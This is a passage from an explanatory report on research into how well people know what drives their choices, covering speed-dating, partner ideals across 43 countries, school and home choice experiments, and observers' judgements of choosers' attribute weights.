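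The differences between men's and women's stated preferences also did not appear in whom they liked. Before the event, men rated the importance of attractiveness at 8.0 on average and women at 7.2, while women rated earning prospects at 7.7 and men at 6.9. Over the event and the following month, however, romantic interest correlated with attractiveness at 0.43 for men and 0.46 for women, and with earning prospects at 0.19 for men and 0.16 for women. Because people may see someone they like as better-looking, Eastwick and Finkel repeated the analysis using the average rating from everyone who had dated that person. The correlations for attractiveness fell to 0.27 for men and 0.29 for women, again with no difference between the sexes. Eastwick, Luchies and colleagues (2014) reached the same conclusion about sex differences in *The Predictive Validity of Ideal Partner Preferences*, a meta-analysis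 of the wider literature.

The students' ratings of how important attractiveness was in an ideal partner correlated at 0.68 with their ratings a month later, so they hadn't been answering at random. Eastwick and Finkel suggested that the students were reporting shared theories about what makes a person appealing, as Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers did with stockings. They also suggested that people who describe an ideal partner calmly may fail to foresee what will attract them in the moment. They tested and rejected some other explanations, including that students held back from people more attractive than themselves. Students liked attractive dates more whether or not they considered themselves attractive.

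Eastwick, Finkel and Alice Eagly found that people preferred potential partners who matched their ideals when they read written descriptions, but that the match made no difference once they had met the person, according to Medical Xpress' *Do you really know what you want in a partner?* (2011). One likely reason is that a written description consists of traits the reader has opinions about, so she can apply her ideals to it directly, while a conversation includes much more. This is a worry for choice experiments because they also use written descriptions. A patient's stated and inferred weights could agree perfectly and still be a poor guide to how she will feel about a treatment once she is taking it.

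### Wanting what everyone wants

Studies of couples seemed to contradict the speed-dating result. They commonly found that people were happier with partners who matched their ideals, with correlations of about 0.2 to 0.4. Researchers usually correlated one person's ideals with the partner's traits across a list of traits, then checked whether a higher correlation went with more satisfaction.

The trouble is that nearly everyone wants a loyal and funny partner, and people who are happy with their partners tend to describe them as loyal and funny. The two lists will then match even if the person's own particular tastes play no part. The usual correction is to subtract the average from every rating first, so that only what is distinctive about the person and the partner remains. In this made-up example, Ana is less keen on religion than most people and keener on humour, and her partner Ben is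 more religious than most and less funny:

| | Loyal | Funny | Religious | Quarrelsome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's ideals | 10 | 10 | 3 | 3 |
| Average person's ideals | 10 | 9 | 5 | 3 |
| Ben's traits | 10 | 7 | 7 | 4 |
| Average partner's traits | 9 | 8 | 5 | 4 |
| Ana minus average | 0 | +1 | −2 | 0 |
| Ben minus average | +1 | −1 | +2 | 0 |

Ana's ideals and Ben's traits correlate at 0.71 before the correction, which makes him look like a good match, but at −0.92 after it. Ben is a decent partner by general standards, but he doesn't fit the ways Ana's ideals differ from other people's.

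*A Worldwide Test of the Predictive Validity of Ideal Partner Preference Matching* (Eastwick, Sparks and colleagues, 2024) applied both versions to 10,358 people in 43 countries. The researchers fixed their analysis plan before collecting the data. Participants rated how desirable 35 traits were in an ideal partner. They then rated their current partner on the same traits and said how they felt about that person. Single participants did this for the person they would most like to be with.

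The standardised effects give the change in liking, in standard deviations, that goes with a one-standard-deviation change in the match. The effect was 0.37 for the uncorrected match and 0.19 for the corrected match. Eastwick and colleagues also calculated how well each partner matched the average participant's ideals, ignoring the stated ideals of the person rating that partner, and this effect was also 0.37. When they put both the match to average ideals and the distinctive match into one model, the effects were 0.34 and 0.11 respectively.

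A useful check on the forecasts of the MBA students' job choices would have been to replace each student's weights with a classmate's. This comparison is close to that check for partners, and a stranger's ideals predict as well as a person's own uncorrected ones. People's own ideals add something, but a matchmaker who ignored clients' stated ideals and looked for generally likeable people would lose only a little accuracy.

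### One trait at a time

Eastwick and colleagues also tested whether people know how much each trait matters to them, which matching across all 35 traits doesn't show. They checked whether a trait was more strongly associated with liking among people who had said they wanted it more. On average, a trait's effect on liking was 0.27, and it rose by only 0.04 for each standard deviation by which a person's ideal exceeded the average. Reliably detecting a difference this small takes about 4,500 people, far more than any earlier study had.

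Stated ideals mattered more for some traits than for others. For warmth and attractiveness, which almost everybody wants, they made practically no difference to how much the trait affected liking. For religiousness, the effect increased by 0.13 with a stronger stated ideal, while the effect over the whole sample was just 0.04. People who wanted a religious partner tended to like religious partners more, and those who didn't want one tended to like them less. Ideals also varied far more for religiousness than for any of the other 34 traits. People seem to be much worse at saying whether they care about looks more than others do than at knowing their tastes when some people want something and others want to avoid it, as with the student who wants to live in New York and the one who doesn't.

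As a group, though, participants described their priorities rather well. Ranking the 35 traits by average stated desirability and by effect on liking gives two lists that correlate at 0.85, although the obviously undesirable traits, such as carelessness, account for some of that agreement. Loyalty came first in one list and second in the other. The nine largest disagreements were over physical traits, which had more effect than people's answers suggested, and traits such as patience and confidence, which had less:

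| Trait | Rank when people said what they wanted | Rank by effect on liking |
|---|---|---|
| A good lover | 12 | 1 |
| Smells good | 15 | 4 |
| Sexy | 19 | 6 |
| Attractive | 16 | 8 |
| Nice body | 26 | 16 |
| A good listener | 5 | 14 |
| Patient | 10 | 18 |
| Calm, emotionally stable | 12 | 20 |
| Confident | 17 | 26 |

Like the MBA students who played down salary, people may have thought it shallow to ask for a nice body. But the second column may also be biased, because the same person rated both the trait and the relationship. Someone in love will probably call her partner a good lover, so part of that trait's apparent effect may come from liking raising the rating. This matters less for the difference between the sexes, unless love affects men's ratings more than women's. Women's stated ideals ranked three measures of attractiveness an average of 13 places too low, and men's about six.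 The effect of attractiveness on liking was nearly the same for heterosexual men (0.46) and heterosexual women (0.45).

### Liking a trait and being moved by it

In *Toward an Integrative Framework for Studying Human Evaluation*, Ledgerwood, Eastwick and Smith (2018) proposed that "preference for a trait" covers two things. A summarized preference is an attitude toward the trait itself, such as liking sweetness. A functional preference is how much the trait drives someone's liking of particular things or people. In an example from *How Do People Translate their Experiences into Abstract Attribute Preferences?*, someone who likes potential partners more the geekier they are has a functional preference for geekiness, even if she has never thought about it.

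If these are separate attitudes, a student who says she values ambition but shows no special liking for ambitious men has still reported her opinion of ambition correctly, and the slope measures a different attitude. This "two different questions" reading of the gap has some support outside dating. In an experiment with fruit juices, the two kinds of preference independently helped to predict which juices people took home, especially when labels gave the amount of the ingredient in question. The abstract attitude therefore affects choices by itself and isn't just a bad measurement of the other one.

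But the distinction doesn't explain the gap in the speed-dating study. Eastwick and Finkel asked students about their ideal partner and also how much each trait would matter in a yes-or-no decision after a four-minute date. The second question is about the functional preference, and the answers to it were no more accurate. The students answered it again a month after the event, when they could draw on a dozen real dates, and those answers weren't reliably related to their slopes either. Perhaps they gave their general opinion of each trait because nothing better came to mind, but they still answered the question inaccurately.

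The two-attitude account also needs an explanation of where the abstract attitude comes from. If people form it by noticing what they have liked, it should roughly summarise their experience. *How Do People Translate their Experiences into Abstract Attribute Preferences?* reports a bias in that step and traces it to the standard of comparison people use. Because this bias can make the summary wrong, poor self-knowledge remains part of the explanation. The new terms are helpful mainly because they separate how strongly a trait affects someone's liking from how well she has noticed that effect.

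People differ little in how strongly a given trait affects their liking for someone, which limits how much they could notice about their own preferences. Eastwick and colleagues had each participant rate three acquaintances as well as their partner, and found that these differences explained only about 3 per cent of the variance in liking. On a standardised scale, the slopes relating a trait to liking therefore have a standard deviation of about √0.03, or 0.17. If people's stated ideals tracked their slopes perfectly, a person whose ideal for a trait was one standard deviation higher would have a slope 0.17 higher. The actual difference was 0.04, which suggests a correlation of a little over 0.2 between how much people say a trait matters and how much it affects their liking. This estimate is rough because the 0.04 comes from ratings of the partner alone and the 3 per cent from ratings of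 all four people.

The worldwide sample helps explain the speed-dating result. Suppose that slopes vary as much among students as in that sample, and that 60 per cent of the variance in a student's liking for her dates is unrelated to the trait. With 11 dates, the error variance of her slope is about 0.6 / 10 = 0.06, twice the true variance of 0.03, so the slope has a reliability of one third. A true correlation of 0.2 would shrink to about 0.12, which a study of 163 people would fail to detect more often than not. Perfect self-knowledge would have produced a correlation of about 0.45, assuming a reliability of 0.6 for the stated weights. The 2008 data are therefore compatible with little or no self-knowledge, but not with a lot.

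### Ideals as a filter

Critics argue that speed-dating removes the stage at which ideals have the most influence. People decide which profiles to answer, which parties to go to and whom to rule out before any conversation starts. At a speed-dating event, the organiser makes those decisions for them by seating everyone opposite everyone else. Eastwick and Finkel cite research on online dating in which men's incomes, but not women's, predicted how many messages they received, and good looks in a photograph increased messages more for women than for men. This behaviour matches the sex differences in stated preferences, though people were responding to profiles rather than to someone they had met.

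Ideals may also act as minimum requirements. Every man at the events attended a respected university, so they may all have met the requirement of a woman who would refuse a partner with no earning prospects. Her slope for earning prospects would then not show her requirement, just as a flat-hunter's choices among affordable flats don't show her maximum rent. Eastwick and Finkel accepted this argument for earning prospects but doubted that it applied to looks, since the students were unlikely to have all exceeded a minimum standard of attractiveness.

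The evidence is weaker for another objection, that four minutes is too short for ideals about a life partner to matter. Ideals and slopes agreed no better among students who wanted a serious relationship than among the others. The expected sex differences were also missing when the students reported on 143 romantic interests from outside the events, whom they had known for about a year on average. In the worldwide data, the corrected match predicted liking about equally well for current partners (0.17) and for people whom single participants wanted to be with (0.19).

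People tend to have partners who resemble what they say they want. Among participants in relationships, the correlation between wanting a trait and having a partner with that trait averaged 0.34, and it was 0.63 for religiousness. Eastwick and colleagues treat this as weak evidence, because people may adjust their ideals to fit the partner they have, or see in their partner what they hoped to find. A religious person may also meet mostly religious people, though choosing to look for a partner at church is a way of acting on an ideal.

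The best evidence for the critics comes from people who stated their ideals before the relationship began. Eastwick and colleagues surveyed a separate group of Americans twice, about three and a half months apart, and 189 of them found a partner in between. The corrected match between their earlier ideals and the new partner predicted how they felt about that partner, with an effect of 0.24. The effect was the same size for people who had been with one partner throughout. Those with new partners can't have adjusted their ideals to fit someone they weren't yet dating, unless they already had that person in mind. Their ideals could still have influenced how they saw the partner.

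The result for the 687 people who stayed single is harder to explain. They rated the person they most wanted to be with, and how well that person matched the ideals they had stated months before had an effect of only 0.01. Among single people in the worldwide survey, who gave their ideals and their ratings in one sitting, the effect was 0.19. Eastwick and colleagues suggest that rejections in the meantime may have changed these people's ideals. Alternatively, a recent reminder of their ideals may lead single people to see those traits in someone they already like, which would mean that asking about ideals produced part of the 0.19.

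## Parents choosing schools and buyers choosing homes

The speed-daters described their ideals a week or more before they met anyone, so they had to forecast what would attract them. Trent Cash and Daniel Oppenheimer, psychologists at Carnegie Mellon University, gave people the easier task of choosing first and then saying how much each attribute counted in the choices they had just made. They call this the Knowledge of Weights method in *Assessing Metacognitive Knowledge in Subjective Decisions* (2024).

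### Fourteen choices, then a question about them

In the version about homes, people imagine they are shopping for a house and pick one of three made-up homes in each of 14 sets. The homes differ in commute, house size, lot size, mortgage as a share of income, school district quality and how attractive other buyers found the house. Each attribute has five levels, which the software combines at random, so a large house is no more likely than a small one to have a big mortgage.

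A hierarchical Bayesian model then estimates each person's weights, pulling uncertain ones towards the group's average, and the importance formula turns them into percentages.

Next, the participants divide 100 per cent among the six attributes according to how much their decisions depended on each. They also rate each attribute's importance from 1 to 9. They are instructed to look back at the choices they made, not to judge how important the attributes are in general.

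This wording removes some possible explanations for a gap, because people have just seen the full range of each attribute and the question is about the same choices that produce the inferred weights. If the two sets of weights still differ, the main remaining explanations are poor self-insight and poor measurement. The ratings are a partial exception. Their scale runs from "not at all important" to "extremely important", so people may still think they are being asked about importance in general.

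Slovic's stockbrokers rated 128 companies in nine or ten hours. Cash and Oppenheimer argue that such long tasks tire people and lead them to take shortcuts they normally wouldn't. But 14 choices give little information about the weight one person puts on each of six attributes.

### Four studies of school choice

Supporters of school choice, the policy of letting parents pick a school instead of assigning children to the nearest one, argue that parents know best what their children need. In *Parental rights or parental wrongs* (2024), Cash and Oppenheimer tested part of this argument in four online studies, in which participants chose 14 times among three imaginary high schools.

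In the first two studies, the schools differed in seven mostly academic attributes: the graduation rate, the pass rate on state tests, the gap in pass rates between advantaged and disadvantaged students, the average score on a college entrance exam, parents' ratings, enrolment in college-level courses and the share of students from ethnic minorities. The third study kept the graduation rate, the pass rate and parents' ratings, and replaced the other four with crime, spending per student, emotional support and teachers' exam scores. In the fourth study, most participants also saw an overall grade for each school.

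The correlations in the table are across people. They show, for example, whether people who said the graduation rate had counted more also made choices that depended on it more. Each figure is an average over the attributes.

| Participants | Stated percentages with inferred weights | Ratings with inferred weights | Simulated perfect self-insight | Choices on which the weights disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
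| 191 people, 78 of them parents | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.79 | 18% |
| 202 parents of teenagers | 0.54 | 0.39 | 0.77 | 16% |
| 214 people, less academic attributes | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.79 | 18% |
| 998 people in five groups, four of which saw an overall grade | 0.45 to 0.50 | 0.34 to 0.39 | 0.69 to 0.75 | 18 to 21% |

Parents of teenagers did no better than the mixed group in the first study. Age, sex, education and income didn't consistently predict who would do well.

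For the last column, Cash and Oppenheimer scored every school twice, once with the participant's stated percentages and once with the inferred weights, and counted how often the top-scoring school differed. If a participant's stated and inferred weights were unrelated, it would differ about two thirds of the time.

The simulations show the best result anyone could expect from the method. For each participant, a computer simulated the choices of someone who used exactly the percentages the participant had stated. The researchers then estimated weights from those choices as usual. Even then, the correlations between the stated and estimated weights were well below 1.

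This ceiling depends on how much people's weights differ. In an early conference poster, *How Well Do Parents Know Their Own Preferences*, Cash and Oppenheimer had put it at 0.89, using randomly assigned weights. Real people's stated weights are probably more alike than random ones, so the method has smaller differences to detect. The ceiling also assumes that people choose without error. A parent who knew her weights perfectly but chose a little carelessly would also fall short of it, so the gap between 0.54 and 0.77 is not entirely due to parents not knowing their own weights.

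### An overall grade for each school

Real parents can look up schools on rating websites, and Cash and Oppenheimer thought a rating might help people know how much weight they gave each attribute. A parent who picks the school with the best grade should find it easy to say so. In the fourth study, they invented a website called the Cash Report, which graded schools from A+ to F. They told half of the people who saw the grades that these depended mainly on the seven academic attributes, and told the other half nothing about the formula.

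Neither version helped, as the correlations were about the same in all five groups, including the one that saw no grades. A poster on the same experiment, *Do aggregate school ratings improve metacognitive knowledge of cue weights*, adds a sixth group, who saw the less academic attributes and were told that the grade summarised them, but did no better.

It was a weak test of the remedy, though, because the researchers generated the grades at random. A school that was excellent on all seven attributes could get an F from a website that claimed to summarise them. Participants had good reason to distrust such a grade, and hardly anyone relied on it alone. A realistic grade would follow the attributes, but then the researchers couldn't have separated the weight participants gave the grade from the weight they gave the attributes.

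The grade is also the attribute that people most clearly understated. Its average inferred weight was 12 to 17 per cent, depending on the group, while its average stated weight was 6 to 12 per cent. Because each person's percentages had to add up to 100, participants must have overstated the other seven attributes combined by the same amount. They may not have wanted to admit that they had followed a grade from a website they had never heard of.

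The estimation method could produce some of this pattern by itself. Noise and the pull towards the group's average both give an ignored attribute some inferred weight, so a participant who ignored the grade and truthfully gave it 0 per cent would seem to have understated it. Similarly, people who decide by one attribute would seem to overstate its weight. In the three studies in which Cash and Oppenheimer developed the method, 8 per cent of participants said they had put more than 70 per cent on a single attribute, but no inferred weight exceeded about 70 per cent, so any of those participants who were right would have seemed to exaggerate.

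### The same buyers on two days

The school studies measured each person once, so they can't separate poor self-insight from noise. One of the homes studies can, because 239 people completed the whole task and then did it again a day or two later with new homes. Cash and Oppenheimer report these average correlations:

| Comparison | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Inferred weights on the two days | 0.47 |
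| Stated percentages on the two days | 0.76 |
| Importance ratings on the two days | 0.78 |
| Stated percentages with inferred weights, first day | 0.54 |
| Stated percentages with inferred weights, second day | 0.53 |

People's inferred weights agreed slightly better with the weights they stated on the same day (0.54) than with their own inferred weights from the other day (0.47). It would be odd to call 0.54 a poor result for the stated weights when the inferred weights they are judged against are this inconsistent across days.

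The noise formula from the studies of expert judges can be turned round to estimate what the correlation would be without noise. Dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the two reliabilities multiplied together gives

0.54 / √(0.47 × 0.76) ≈ 0.90

The calculation is this report's own, not Cash and Oppenheimer's. Taken literally, it means that buyers who truly put more weight on an attribute nearly always say so, and that most of the apparent lack of self-insight comes from measuring the weights badly.

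The correction may go too far, because it treats every difference between the two days as error. Suppose a buyer does the task on Monday after an hour in traffic. She gives the commute a lot of weight and says so. On Tuesday she gives it less weight and says that too. She has described her choices correctly both times, but the correction treats the change in her inferred weights as noise and so credits her twice for the same knowledge. The participants thought their weights had hardly changed, with an average answer of 2 on a scale from 1 ("stayed exactly the same") to 5 ("changed drastically"), although they could be wrong.

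To find the source of the instability, Cash and Oppenheimer used the utilities they had estimated for each person on the first day to simulate that person's second set of choices without error. The weights inferred from the simulated choices correlated with the first day's weights at 0.75. The method can therefore recover stable weights fairly well if someone applies them perfectly, and the researchers attribute much of the drop from 0.75 to 0.47 to people applying their preferences inconsistently.

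Using 0.75 instead of 0.47 lowers the corrected correlation from 0.90 to 0.72. Which figure is fairer depends on whether slips count as noise. A buyer might mean to put the mortgage first but overlook it in three of her 14 choices. Her inferred weight for the mortgage falls, while her stated weight still describes the rule she was trying to follow. If the aim is to test whether she knows her rule, which she does, the slips are noise and 0.90 is nearer the truth. The lower figure is nearer if the aim is to test whether she knows exactly what drove those 14 choices, which she doesn't. Even so, 0.72 is probably too low, because choices made without slips reveal weights more precisely than human choices can.

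Some people may have repeated the percentages they remembered from the day before. This would have the opposite effect, making the stated weights look more reliable than they are and the correction too small.

The result also depends on the scale used. Cash and Oppenheimer converted the weights to logarithms before comparing them, because percentages that must add up to 100 can produce spurious correlations. On a logarithmic scale, the difference between 1 and 2 per cent counts as much as the difference between 20 and 40, so small errors about unimportant attributes greatly distort the comparison. An earlier poster, *Evaluating Metacognition in Subjective, Multi-attribute Choice* (2023), reports results for the same 239 people in percentages. On that scale, stated and inferred weights correlated at 0.65 on the first day and 0.68 on the second, with reliabilities of 0.60 for the inferred weights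 and 0.80 for the stated ones. The same correction for unreliability raises the correlations to 0.94 and 0.98.

The school studies also used plain percentages. Correcting their correlations for noise, using the reliabilities of 0.60 and 0.80 from the homes study, raises them from 0.45–0.54 to 0.65–0.78. This estimate is rough because reliabilities may differ across people and attributes. But it suggests that noise explains less of the gap for schools than for homes, and that people were somewhat unsure what had driven their choices of school. The reason for this is unclear. Inexperience is a poor explanation because parents of teenagers did no better. The difficulty of telling academic attributes apart doesn't fully explain it either, because replacing four of them didn't help.

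### Homes, jobs, colleges and partners

The method gave similar results for other decisions. Cash and Oppenheimer randomly assigned 825 people to choose among homes, jobs, colleges or people on a dating app. On the logarithmic scale, the average correlation between stated and inferred weights was between 0.48 and 0.51 in all four groups. For simulated people with perfect self-insight, it was between 0.59 and 0.65, and the difference from real participants was statistically significant only for homes.

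Two other measures separated real from simulated people more clearly. On one, stated and inferred weights favoured different options in 14 to 17 per cent of real participants' choices, but only 6 to 7 per cent of simulated ones. As in the school studies, the simulated people never chose inconsistently, so this comparison also counts inconsistency as a lack of self-insight.

The result for dating is surprising because stated and inferred weights hardly agreed in the speed-dating studies. The dating-app participants read about attributes such as education and political affiliation in a table and described choices they had already made, while the speed-daters met real people. Either difference could explain the better agreement, but the agreement fits the earlier finding that people apply their ideals to written descriptions and not to people they meet in person.

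Morris, Carlson and colleagues found higher average correlations, from 0.57 to 0.86, in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (2025). But they computed each person's correlation across nine attributes, collected 100 choices per person and allowed for shortcuts.

*Worth the Weight* compared language models with 436 people on the homes task. ChatGPT-4o's reported weights reflected its choices less well than people's did, whereas three more advanced models (ChatGPT 5, Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash) did as well as people or better. Some of that advantage could come from consistency, because a model that applied the same weights in every choice would score higher than a person with equally good self-insight who applied them less consistently.

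### Forecasting the other day's choices

Cash and Oppenheimer also used each person's weights from one day of the two-day study to predict which homes that person picked on the other day, a comparison that doesn't need the correction. Guessing would have been right a third of the time.

| Weights used for the forecast | Choices made on the same day | Choices made on the other day |
|---|---|---|
| Inferred weights | 93% | 83 to 84% |
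| Stated percentages | 82 to 83% | 81 to 82% |

Inferred weights predict choices made on a different day about two percentage points more accurately than stated weights do, a small but statistically significant lead. Their lead is much larger on the choices researchers used to estimate them, because they fit both the person's tastes and that day's mistakes. When the forecast is for a different day, accuracy falls by about ten points for inferred weights and by one or two for stated weights.

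In the school studies, stated and inferred weights favoured different schools in 16 to 21 per cent of choices, but parents who acted on their stated weights would not necessarily choose wrongly that often. In the homes study, the two sets of weights disagreed in 16 per cent of choices, yet they predicted the same person's next choice almost equally well. The stated weights must therefore have been the better guide in many of those disagreements.

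The forecasts are less impressive as evidence of self-insight. For both kinds of weight, the researchers used people's choices to infer which levels of each attribute they liked best, so even the forecasts from stated percentages relied partly on choices. The attributes were also unrelated by design, a condition in which Dawes's equal weights do well, so measuring how much the stated percentages added would require comparing them with an equal-weight forecast.

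### Weights and enjoyment

If knowing one's weights is useful, people who know them should make choices they are happier with. Cash and Oppenheimer tested this with 220 people and pop songs, which were described by tempo, length, decade, type of artist, how acoustic they were and how easy to dance to. Participants made 14 choices among imaginary songs, then chose among three real songs based on descriptions. They then stated their weights, listened to all three songs and rated their enjoyment of each from 0 to 100.

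Only 40 per cent gave their highest rating to the song they had chosen. About 34 per cent would have done so by chance, given how popular each song was. People evidently could predict little from the descriptions about what they would enjoy, however well they knew how much each attribute mattered to them.

The researchers had predicted that people who chose their favourite song would have stated weights closer to their inferred ones. The difference was in that direction but not statistically significant. Among people who did not choose their favourite song, those whose stated and inferred weights were further apart gave up more enjoyment, with a correlation of 0.22. A mismatch one standard deviation larger went with a loss of about four more points out of 100.

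The researchers hadn't planned to analyse this group alone, though the link remained, at 0.19, when they added everyone who had chosen well. They describe the evidence as suggestive. Carelessness could also explain it, because a participant who clicks through the choices without much thought will have badly estimated weights and is more likely to pick a song she doesn't like. To show that self-insight makes people happier with their choices, an experiment would have to improve self-insight in some participants and not others.

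### How much parents need to know

Cash and Oppenheimer argue, based on the school studies, that parents lack the self-insight to make the most of school choice, and so are likely to look for the wrong information and pick schools that don't suit them. They advise policymakers to reduce the amount of information parents have to weigh.

The two-day study and the question its participants answered both give reasons to doubt this. Cash and Oppenheimer write that more than 18 per cent of the choices in their first study would have been different if people had applied the weights they "claimed to have preferred". But the participants had reported the weights they thought they had used, not the ones they would prefer to use. A mother who thinks test results made up 20 per cent of her decision, when they made up 30, may still have picked the school she wants. Parents can choose well without being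 able to describe how they chose, just as Broker B could presumably pick shares whether or not he could divide 100 points correctly.

Cash and Oppenheimer point out that real decisions may be harder, because parents can face dozens of schools and far more than seven attributes. But real parents also have more reason to think carefully, and may visit the schools. Nobody in these studies chose a real school, so the studies can't show which difference matters more.

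Stated weights matter most when somebody else acts on them, for example when a school district asks parents what it should improve. The district needs to know whether the average stated weight of each attribute matches the average inferred weight. Cash and Oppenheimer worry that such polls will mislead, but their across-person correlations don't measure this. If every parent overstated the importance of the graduation rate by ten percentage points, the correlation for that attribute would stay the same, while the district would spend its money on the wrong thing. If parents' errors were large but went in different directions, the correlation would be low, but the poll's averages could still be right. For the overall grade, the average stated and inferred weights didn't match in any of the four groups that saw it.

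## Choosers compared with observers who saw the same choices

A parent who says that the graduation rate counted most in her choices of school may know this from following her own thinking. She may also have noticed that she kept picking schools with high graduation rates, as anyone watching her could, or assumed that a sensible parent would pick them. The studies of schools and homes can't distinguish between these explanations, because they only compared what people said with what they chose. Adam Morris, Ryan Carlson, Hedy Kober and M. J. Crockett had a second group watch the choices and try to describe how much weight the chooser gave each attribute. If choosers know their weights only from common sense and from watching their own choices, the observers should describe them just as well.

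### A hundred choices and six ways to make them

Morris and colleagues first studied the choosers. In two experiments, Americans made 100 choices between two imaginary homes to rent. A table gave each home's level on nine attributes, such as size, kitchen quality and the amount of traffic nearby, and the software made people wait seven seconds before choosing so that they would read it. Everyone in the first experiment saw the same pairs of homes, and each person in the second saw a different set. A third experiment used real films, with users' ratings of qualities such as plot, dialogue and cinematography as the attributes. Participants had to watch the trailer of one film they had picked, so their choices had a small consequence. After exclusions, the three experiments had 237, 251 and 235 participants.

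The researchers found in simulations that they needed this many choices to measure one person's weights accurately. They estimated each person's weights from that person's choices alone, whereas hierarchical Bayes also uses everyone else's.

Morris and colleagues also allowed for three shortcuts, whereas most earlier studies had fitted the same additive model to everyone, as if each person had weighed every attribute. A person might decide by a single attribute, might count several attributes equally and ignore the rest, or might notice only which home is better on each attribute and not by how much. The third shortcut can be combined with either of the first two or with full weights, so there are six possible methods, including the one with no shortcuts.

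The method can change the choice even when the weights stay the same. Suppose a renter gives size a weight of 0.6, the kitchen 0.3 and quiet 0.2, with every attribute scored from 0 to 1. Home A scores 0.5 for size, 0.9 for the kitchen and 0.9 for quiet. Home B scores 0.7, 0.5 and 0.6.

| Method | Home A | Home B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full weights, actual scores | 0.75 | 0.69 | A |
| Full weights, better or worse only | 0.5 | 0.6 | B |
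| Equal weights, actual scores | 2.3 | 1.8 | A |
| Equal weights, better or worse only | 2 | 1 | A |
| Size alone, actual scores | 0.5 | 0.7 | B |
| Size alone, better or worse only | 0 | 1 | B |

The last two methods always favour the same home, but they predict different patterns of mistakes. Someone who looks at actual sizes should make more mistakes when the homes are nearly the same size, while someone who notices only which home is larger should make mistakes equally often on every pair.

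To identify a person's method, the software calculates how probable their 100 choices are under each method, averaged over all the weights that method allows. This penalises the more flexible methods, because most of the weights they allow fit the choices badly. In tests on simulated choosers, the procedure identified the right shortcuts at least 80 per cent of the time and recovered the weights almost perfectly. Only 40 per cent of the real participants used full weights and actual scores.

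After the last choice, participants read a description of each shortcut and rated how well it fitted what they had done. To state their weights, they rated how much they had cared about each attribute on a 100-point scale, ticked the attributes they had cared about at all, and named the one they had used most. The researchers combined these three answers according to the decision method that best fitted the person's choices, so someone who appeared to decide by one attribute was judged mainly on whether she named the right one. This scoring is generous to participants, because it picks out the most relevant of their answers even if they can't describe their method. Morris and colleagues say that other ways of comparing the weights gave similar results.

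### Better at weights than at methods

Morris and colleagues computed a within-person correlation for each participant, over the nine attributes, and then averaged:

| | Homes, same pairs for everyone | Homes, new pairs for each person | Films |
|---|---|---|---|
| All participants | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| Without people who used a single attribute | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| Also without attributes that people said they had ignored | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.51 |
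| Only each person's three heaviest attributes | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.42 |
| Named the whole method correctly | 35% | 36% | 47% |

About half the people in the homes experiments decided by a single attribute, compared with 15 per cent in the film experiment. Such a person gets a perfect correlation just by naming that attribute, and most could name it. This is real self-knowledge, but of an easy kind. It isn't the main reason for the high averages, since leaving these people out lowers them by only 0.04 or 0.05 (second row). Knowing which attributes one ignored isn't the main reason either.

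The figures for films are lower throughout. This may be because more people combined several attributes, which are harder to report than one. The inferred weights may also be less accurate for films. A real film with a good plot probably tends to have good dialogue too, so it is hard to tell from a person's choices which of the two they care about.

People were much less accurate about how they had combined the attributes. Guessing among the six methods would be right 17 per cent of the time, so 35 to 47 per cent is well above chance, but most people still got at least one shortcut wrong. Those who had used a given shortcut were only about twice as likely to report it as those who hadn't. A formula can therefore give the wrong recommendation even when the stated weights are accurate. The renter in the example might state her weights perfectly but notice only which home is better on each attribute,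 and so want home B. An adviser who multiplied her weights by the actual scores would recommend home A.

Morris and colleagues also described the homes task to 147 decision scientists, most of them academics or graduate students, and asked them to predict the average correlation. The average prediction was 0.44. Only three people predicted 0.80 and nobody predicted more. Senior faculty were further off than graduate students, with an average of 0.32. But the decision scientists predicted, on average, that 36 per cent of people would name their own method correctly, which was almost exactly right.

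The specialists' low forecasts for weights probably reflect the older studies of self-insight. Morris and colleagues argue that those studies underestimated people's self-insight by assuming everyone chose the same way. They regard their own figures as a lower limit because any error in their models would also make people look less accurate than they were.

The length of the task in the homes experiments is a reason to doubt this. Cash and Oppenheimer kept their task to 14 choices because they thought that more than 100 would push people into deciding by one attribute, and about half of the people in the homes experiments decided that way. If the length of the task made people simplify how they chose, it also made their way of choosing easier to describe. Excluding the people who used a single attribute only partly solves this problem, because the others may have simplified too, for instance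 by counting three attributes equally and ignoring six.

People also differed widely, from almost perfect accuracy to worse than chance. The researchers could not predict accuracy from tests of attention and reasoning, experience with choosing homes or films, or a questionnaire about how much insight people thought they had into themselves. Some of the variation must be noise, because each person's correlation covers just nine attributes. Nobody did the task twice, so it isn't clear how much of the variation would remain on another day.

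The results don't seem to carry over to every kind of choice. In an undergraduate thesis, *What You Bring to the Table*, Farber (2026) had 471 people make 27 choices, each between two foods that differed on nine attributes, and also rank the attributes. Only 12.9 per cent ranked first the attribute that was most important in their choices, when guessing would give about 11 per cent. Farber concluded that people had little insight into their food choices. But 27 choices are few for nine attributes, and more than half of the participants followed no strategy that the analysis could identify. We can't show that someone ranked the wrong attribute first if her choices don't reveal a clear top attribute.

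### Paying someone else to watch

Morris and colleagues recruited 300 people to observe choices between homes and 300 to observe choices between films. After exclusions, 212 and 209 remained, respectively. Each observer followed one chooser from the first homes experiment or the film experiment. For each pair of options, the observer saw what the chooser had seen, waited seven seconds, learned which option the chooser had taken and pressed the same button. After 100 pairs, the observer answered the same questions about the chooser's weights and method that the chooser had answered. Unlike the choosers, observers earned a bonus for accuracy.

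The choosers still did better than the observers. Their average correlation was 0.17 higher for homes and 0.25 higher for films, so the observers averaged about 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for films. The choosers' answers explained about twice as much of the variance in the inferred weights for homes and about five times as much for films. Choosers were also 24 to 35 per cent more likely to name the right method.

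This counts against the strongest version of Nisbett and Wilson's view, which holds that people explain their own choices as an outsider would. The observers had the same general ideas about what matters in a home, and they saw every choice. If the choosers had relied only on those ideas and the choices themselves, the two groups should have been equally accurate.

But the observers' correlation of 0.63 also shows that much of the choosers' accuracy requires no introspection. About half of the choosers decided by one attribute, and an observer can easily spot someone who takes the larger home every time. The high correlations for homes are therefore weaker evidence of introspection than they seem. The film experiment is better evidence because the choosers had a larger advantage over the observers, even though the correlation was lower.

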